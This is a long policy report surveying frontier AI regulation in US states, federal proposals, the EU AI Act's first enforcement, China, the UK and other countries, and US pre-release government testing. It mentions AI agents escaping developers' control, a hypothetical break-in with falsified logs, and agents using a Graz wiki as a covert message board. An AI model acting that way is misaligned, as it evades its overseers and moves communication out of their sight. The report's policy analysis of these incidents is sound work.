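The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. Officials review it and may pass it to other parts of government, including federal agencies. The public will not see it, because all three states exempt these reports from their public records laws, but anonymised summaries are due every year, starting in January 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and in 2029 in Illinois.

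A company that stayed silent would risk a fine of up to $1 million in each of the three states for a first violation, or $3 million in total. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone would not deter a company of this size, but embarrassment, lawsuits and the attention of other regulators might.

### What SB 53's first year shows

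Companies can comply with SB 53 while disclosing very little. Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in *Congress Should Do Something*, written just over five months after the law took effect. xAI published a framework that described its practices only in cursory, general terms. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do.

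There is little other evidence about compliance, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group pointed out that SB 53 contains no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

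Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, view SB 53 more favourably, as a way of generating evidence for later policy in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and then verifies what they say. The text of the law supports the claim about trust better than the claim about verification. Officials can read what developers send them, and the Attorney General can sue, but SB 53 creates no inspectors and requires no audit. *Trust but Verify* itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the paper have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well, though some now have a stake in it.

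Enforcement is even harder to judge. A penalty would be visible, since the Attorney General has to go to court to collect one, and Bullock's account of the early months includes no such case. Companies may have complied, but it is equally possible that there has been little to enforce because so few events meet the definition and the duties are so easy to satisfy. The first anonymised summary should at least show whether developers have reported anything.

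### Attempts to displace state law

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would be the quickest way to remove these rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Since 2025, the government's allies have tried to stop the states through legislation, litigation and compromise.

In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, without putting anything in their place. Laws that made AI easier to deploy would have been exempt. Supporters shortened the moratorium from ten years to five in search of a compromise, but in July the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove it from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

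On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force, which would challenge state AI laws in court on grounds such as interference with interstate commerce. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify especially burdensome state laws, and states that had them could lose some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers have to comply with state laws until the task force persuades a judge to block them. In November 2026 the National Law Review was still advising companies not to pause their state compliance programmes in the hope of preemption.

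The compromise came in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would exchange preemption for federal rules. Obernolte had supported the moratorium, and Bullock reports that the Mythos announcement motivated Trahan to join. Some of the draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53, but it also has several features that the state laws lack:

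- CAISI would move out of NIST, receive $100 million a year and oversee the new rules.
- The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the documents companies publish.
- Large developers would hire federally licensed auditors within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditors would judge whether safeguards were adequate as well as whether the company had complied.
- Each day of a violation would count separately, with a maximum fine of $1 million a day.

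Under the draft's daily fine, a company that withheld a required document for 30 days might owe $30 million, whereas the state laws do not explicitly increase the penalty the longer a violation lasts. However, the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft may be more lenient in some cases, because it appears to cap fines at $1 million a day, while the state laws would let fines for several violations on the same day add up.

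In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still enforce laws of general application and rules on what happens after deployment. The clause would almost certainly block SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but its effect on other laws is uncertain. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case, the Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a forbidden regulation of slaughterhouses, because slaughterhouses were the businesses that had to change. A state rule on chatbots for children could be blocked in the same way if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock also thinks the draft would displace parts of AI laws in Texas and Colorado.

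Obernolte has also introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a formal bill with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Its clearest difference from the draft is an emergency power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Neither Bullock nor the Future of Privacy Forum mentions such a power in the Great American AI Act, and Bullock complains that the draft does not make clear what happens when an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would also require audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The law firm's summary does not mention whether the bill would preempt state law.

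### One federal rule or many state rules

The usual argument for a single national rule is that developers should not have to follow fifty different state rules. *The high price of regulating AI*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that companies would build the strictest state's requirements into every product, so one state would in effect regulate the whole country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also warned of a patchwork of rules if states took very different approaches to frontier AI.

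State laws on frontier AI have mostly not become a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states' laws share a core template, with nearly identical definitions and thresholds. In the invented incident above, the strictest rule does become the national one, because a developer that must tell Illinois within 72 hours gains little from California's 15 days, but this adds little burden. The complaint is stronger against the many other state AI laws, on subjects such as hiring and chatbots, than against these three.

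Bullock makes a better argument for federal law, which is that states lack the capacity to supervise frontier developers. Under Illinois's SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors have reason to compete by being the least demanding. A regulator could counter this with licences and detailed standards, but the law grants no explicit power to impose them. The Commerce Department has decades of experience with such rules. Bullock adds that officials cannot build this expertise during a crisis. He also argues that without legislation the government will keep improvising, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable model.

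However, greater capacity helps only if the federal government uses it. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has signalled scepticism about AI safety and that the department might not make the new system a priority. Under the draft, states could not fill the gap for three years.

Another reason to keep state rules is that states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and they could respond to new risks in 2027, 2028 and 2029. A broad federal preemption clause would block those responses and might leave the country with a framework designed for the models of 2026. Bullock therefore judges that the Great American AI Act would do more harm than good as written, while calling it the best federal framework yet proposed. Bullock would accept a narrower trade in which federal audit, transparency and reporting rules replaced only their state equivalents.

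That trade seems better than either extreme, and the states have already prepared for part of it. California and New York can let a company satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois has a similar clause that covers its whole law, but it applies only if the federal rule also requires comparable audits. A federal law could use these clauses to reduce duplication without preempting state law.

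### The new Congress

In the November 2026 election, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The National Law Review now considers Congress far less likely to preempt state laws, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles. They include enforceable safety standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Her list of reportable incidents includes the loss of control over autonomous agents, so the break-in of 1 March would probably be reportable even if the logs had not been falsified.

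Trahan's newer draft, the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue developers when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Unlike the draft Trahan wrote with Obernolte, it would not preempt state law.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Some Democrats prefer a federal charter like a bank's. A bank cannot operate without a charter, and the authority that grants it also supervises the bank, so a similar system for AI would bring American law close to a permission regime. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

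None of these can become law on Democratic votes alone if President Trump objects. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published on 17 November, gives Democrats 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44. Those figures leave ten House seats and one Senate seat unassigned, so they are not final. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill, the arithmetic is:

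| | Votes needed | Democrats counted | Republicans needed | If Democrats won every unassigned seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, to end a filibuster | 60 | 55 | 5 | 4 |
| Senate, to override a veto | 67 | 55 | 12 | 11 |
| House, to override a veto | 290 | 256 | 34 | 24 |

Winning five Republican senators looks feasible for a moderate bill. An override would need twelve, about a quarter of the Republicans in the chamber, which is much harder and makes the Senate the main obstacle. Senators of both parties sometimes vote together on AI-related questions. On 9 November they voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that covers federal permits and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. But senators can more easily vote to protect customers from higher electricity bills than to place binding duties on developers against the president's wishes.

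Democrats are also less united than the table implies. According to the National Law Review, they disagree about licensing, charters, liability and taxation. Supporters of AI rules could avoid a direct confrontation with the president by attaching the rules to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence authorisation. They could instead write a bill he would sign. Londono (2026) recommends this in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, arguing from a libertarian position that the threat of a veto favours light regulation.

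In mid-November, Crowell & Moring thought the outgoing Congress might act on chip exports in its final weeks, but did not suggest the same for frontier safety. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress convenes, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Committees can act sooner, and House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. That deadline is shorter than the states' usual 72 hours and 15 days, but compliance is voluntary. From January, Democrats will be able to back such requests with subpoenas.

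### Where the statutes stop

No American statute limits how a developer trains a frontier model. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid large developers from developing or operating one there without a current disclosure statement. The company must file its name, addresses, owners and contacts and pay its share of the administrative costs. Although this requirement resembles licensing, officials do not assess the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

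The statutes cover internal use only slightly more. The transparency report is due when a developer releases a model to outsiders, so a model used only inside the company never needs one. The developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, and the state receives confidential summaries of those risks every three months or on another schedule. California lets the developer choose the alternative schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to it.

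None of the three laws gives officials the power to block a release. A developer could publish an assessment showing a serious danger and release the model the same day without breaking any of them, provided that its own framework allowed this. The state could punish the developer for a false statement about the risk, but not for accepting the risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

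The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would fill this gap most directly, since it would cover development and internal use as well as release. Until Congress passes that act or a similar one, a state official who receives an alarming report can forward it to the federal administration, which would have to rely on persuasion or on powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

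## Rules in the European Union, China and other countries

The European Union's AI Act lets officials take a dangerous model off the market, which none of the American state laws does. The European Commission has been able to use that power since 2 August 2026. China checks AI services before the public can use them, mainly for forbidden content. Most other governments, including the United Kingdom, rely on developers' cooperation. The United Kingdom has a respected testing body but no law on frontier AI.

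### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

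The Commission could use its power to designate to cover efficient models that fall below the European threshold. By the rough calculation in the first section, DeepSeek's V4-Pro is slightly below it before counting its later training stages. The Commission can also move the threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months.

A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Companies reserve computing power well before a large training run, so they can give notice before the model exists. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, but must show this from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations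 for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

1. Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from developing the model as well as from its sale and use.
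3. Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that these risks include nuclear or biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and models that escape human control.

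These duties go further than California's SB 53, because they require a developer to reduce a risk rather than just explain whether and how it manages it. But the Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, and developers do much of the testing themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described testing by outside experts as an obligation for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 itself, however, mentions only evaluation and adversarial testing. The more detailed expectations about outside experts come from a voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed.

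Under the American laws, the developer would not have to report the invented break-in of 1 March 2027, because it caused only $40 million of damage and no injuries. It would probably have to report the break-in in Europe, because the AI Act counts serious harm to property as a serious incident and has no billion-dollar minimum. This depends on whether the Act covers a model used only inside the company, which lawyers and officials have been arguing about since the autumn.

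### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models directly, without going through national regulators. It has four main powers:

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Test the model, with access to source code if needed | The information is insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
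| 93 | Request safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent |

The AI Office can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and the European Commission's *Article 92* requires the company to give them access or face a fine. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows it to request a recall, and a company that ignores such a request risks a fine. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company, and it can make any promises the company offers there binding.

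The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. So a start-up with hardly any revenue could face a substantial penalty in Europe, unlike in the three American states.

A recall would achieve less against a model with published weights, because thousands of people might already have copies.

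The Act lets developers release a model without waiting for approval, but officials can remove it from the market afterwards. This puts the Act between required tests and permission before release on the scale in the first section.

### The first four months of enforcement

Developers had a year to adjust between August 2025, when their duties began, and the date the enforcement powers took effect. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It still prefers these talks and uses its formal powers only when talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

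The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

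The summer's incidents soon became the main subject. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission said that the company had filed an incident report. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before confirming it publicly (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. On 11 September Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

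*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October. The office sent more questions on 6 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

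Both companies had replied by 24 November. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet penalised either company, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

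### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The coming proceedings may depend on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the agents that escaped (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). But a Commission official told journalists that, although the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

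That reading doesn't fit easily with the ordinary meaning of putting a product on the market, since neither company was offering the escaped agents to anyone. A narrower argument seems stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell covered models in Europe, and Article 55 requires them to assess risks from the development of those models. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument works well if the escaped model was already on sale or was a version of one that was, but badly if it was a completely new model that nobody outside the company had used.

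The Commission also needs a European connection. Hugging Face is an American company, which may be why officials keep asking which incidents affected the EU. The wiki in Graz has a clearer connection, though that case did much less damage.

If the companies win this argument, Europe will have a gap similar to the American one. A developer could keep its most capable model for internal use, and the AI Office would have little authority over the model until the developer decided to sell it.

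### Whether the AI Office can do the job

The AI Office has strong powers but a small staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two numbers cover different groups of staff, but 36 people is very few to examine models from several companies that each release new ones every few months.

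Lack of information is an equally serious problem. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing. Developers cannot report what they do not know, even when they have a duty to report. An open letter from Pour Demain, The Future Society and the French AI safety centre CeSIA therefore asked EU leaders for the capacity to check what companies declare, including their evaluation results and how much computation they use.

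American pressure may also discourage enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

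By that standard the record is mixed. The AI Office asked questions within a month and may open formal cases within six, which is quick for a new regulator, but no developer is known to have changed or withdrawn a model because of the Act. Frontier AI in the EU is clearly not "unregulated" in the first sense, because binding rules exist. The second sense depends on whether anyone enforces them, and the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will be much better evidence of that than anything so far.

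### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In 2026 the EU delayed only part of its AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which are systems used for sensitive purposes, whatever model they run on. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring and biometric identification, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

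The duties for frontier models still apply from their original dates. The amending articles do not change Articles 51 to 55, which classify general-purpose models and set their providers' duties, nor do they change the Commission's powers over those models or the fines in Article 101. The only change to the chapter on general-purpose models is in Article 56. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice formal legal approval and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

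The Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would normally include a chatbot like ChatGPT. For these systems it can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The inspection power covers the rules for AI systems, not the systemic-risk duties for models, so officials can't use it to search a laboratory on suspicion that an unreleased model is dangerous.

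### China

Chinese regulators review generative AI services before launch, but mostly for content. The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model registers with local officials through a simpler process.

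A technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024 shows what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks in five categories: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights and unreliable answers. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 of them at random and needs acceptable answers to 90%. It must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

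Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a noticeable mark and hidden data in the file. Platforms that carry the material have to look for the hidden data and warn users.

These rules have little to do with models that escape control or help somebody build a biological weapon. Chinese authorities have started to address such dangers, but mostly in documents that do not bind developers. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no specific requirements for developers.

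The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore train the country's most capable model and use it only for its own research without going through the security assessment. Ethics rules for science and technology reach a little further. Since December 2023 they have required experts to review some research before it goes ahead, including work on highly autonomous decision systems for uses that carry safety or health risks. However, the rules don't single out frontier models in their list of sensitive research, and they depend heavily on committees that research organisations set up themselves.

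China's written rules are strict about what public chatbots say but surprisingly relaxed about what happens inside a laboratory. They probably understate the government's influence. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The government could presumably also tell a company informally not to release a model. Outsiders would find it difficult to learn of such instructions, and developers could not predict them.

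### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute on frontier AI, although the governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. UK AISI tests models with developers' permission, and the committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

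The House of Commons committee, seven of whose eleven members belong to Labour, published its report on 18 November 2026. It identified ten gaps:

1. No definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. Too little control over training, containment and internal use before release
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release
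6. No mandatory incident reporting
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release, as when a developer publishes a model's weights
9. Inadequate liability and compensation for victims
10. Weak protection for whistleblowers

The EU already addresses the second, sixth and seventh gaps at least in part, and the American state laws address incident reporting and whistleblowers. Closing the fourth and fifth gaps would take Britain further than either the EU or those states. If a developer had to control an internal model before release and then produce evidence that it was safe, officials could act before an incident like those of July 2026 instead of asking about it afterwards.

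A legal power to obtain access could also let UK AISI be blunter when it disagrees with a company. At present it has to consider whether a harsh finding will lead the company to withhold its next model. But using legal powers might lose it some of the informal help that companies now give. The committee wants to protect that cooperation as well as add legal powers, and the two aims may conflict.

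According to the committee, most of the leading models come from developers based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British minister could not halt a training run in Texas, for example. But Britain would still have some influence, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Parliament could attach duties to the sale of models in Britain, as the EU has done for its own market. It is harder to know whether a company would accept British conditions for a market much smaller than Europe's.

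The committee cannot make law, and the government may reject its recommendations. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

### South Korea, Japan, India and the Gulf

South Korea has gone further than Britain. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires operators of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The computation threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's and ten times Europe's. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

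Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the Act contains no penalties. India's government published guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing law and voluntary measures instead of a new AI statute. It has since tightened its rules on labelling synthetic media, which affect online platforms much more than the training of frontier models. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have relied on national strategies, ethical principles and data protection law, and both are trying to attract AI companies and data centres.

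| | Duties aimed at frontier developers | Do they cover a model kept in-house? | Maximum fine under those duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Disputed | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| South Korea | Manage risks and report to the ministry | Not clearly | 30 million won |
| China | None specific; assessment of public services | No | None specific |
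| Japan | General duty to cooperate | No | None |
| United Kingdom, India, UAE, Saudi Arabia | None | No | None |

Differences between national rules matter less than they seem to in countries where nobody trains a frontier model. If India adopted the EU's rules, the immediate effect would be on American and Chinese companies that sell there. But lightly regulated countries would matter a great deal if developers could escape stricter rules by moving to them.

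### Could a developer move to a country without rules?

A frontier developer would find it very hard to move its whole business to another country. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with its share of the server, networking and cooling, so that many would need about 2.4 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, but few countries could quickly supply even half this much.

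Moving one training run is much easier. A site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40% efficiency, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days:

10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds.

Such a training run would need about 140 megawatts, and the first phase of the large AI campus that American and Emirati companies are building in Abu Dhabi is designed for 200. A country that regulated only training could therefore lose some training runs to its neighbours, while the developer's headquarters and most of its staff stayed where they were.

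The need for chips is the main restraint on such a move. The best chips are American designs, and the US government can require a licence to ship them to the Gulf, so a company that moved to Abu Dhabi to avoid US regulation would still need US approval for its hardware. It would also have to persuade several hundred scarce researchers to relocate or work remotely, and investors to accept a less familiar legal system.

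The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer that moved from San Francisco to Dubai would therefore have the same duties under the Act unless it stopped selling in Europe. If it earned 20% of its revenue there, leaving would cost it that 20% every year, while the largest fine for a breach is 3% of turnover. The threat of a fine alone should rarely drive a company out, although an order to redesign its main product might.

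The known cases mostly involve companies that withheld products or threatened to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta declined to offer European users some models that can process images, citing unpredictable regulation. Its complaint was mainly about data protection, and Meta stayed in the United States.

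The closest thing to an actual relocation is Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Even though Manus had moved, China's commerce ministry then announced that it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it had no frontier training operation to move, and it seems to have moved more because of American investment than because of safety rules.

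Market-access rules have a large weakness, because they reach a developer through its customers and so do nothing about a model with no customers in the regulated market. A company could train a model in a permissive country and use it there for its own research, or sell it only to the host government, without having to report to the EU. Somebody could also publish the weights from that country, and Europeans could download them even if the developer had never complied with European law.

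## Government testing before a model is released

The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but by then people are already using it. The US government tries to examine the most capable models before release, although no federal law requires developers to cooperate. The procedure comes from section 3 of President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

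### The procedure in the June order

The order gave three agencies 60 days to design the process. They were the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian bodies defend their networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency. The process has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's cyber capabilities, and choose the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
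2. A developer asks the government about a model it is building. The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

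Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, although press accounts often described a 30-day review before public release. It adds that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. If a developer planned to give partners access on 1 March 2027, it would hand the model to the government by 30 January. If the partners then kept it to themselves for two months, the public would get it on 1 May, 91 days after the handover.

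Under the May draft's 90-day window, the developer in this example would have handed over the model by 1 December 2026. Examiners would have had three times as long to test it, but the model would probably have been less finished, since developers keep changing a model and its safeguards until shortly before launch. A long window is most useful for studying what a model can do. Examiners need the final version to check the safeguards customers will encounter, and few companies would leave a finished product idle for three months.

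Section 3 also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it applies only to Section 3. Under Section 5, agencies keep their powers under other laws, and the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. The Commerce Department was therefore able to use export law against Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order.

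The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall below a threshold based on it.

The NSA's director helps to write the standard and then applies it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. This would improve the technical judgement and leave the final decision with officials, but the process would take somewhat longer.

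### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires the benchmark to be kept secret, but not the framework. However, a White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. On 4 August officials went through the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing could find it hard to decide whether to opt in.

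Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Companies should submit versions as close to release as possible. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several agencies take part in the review.

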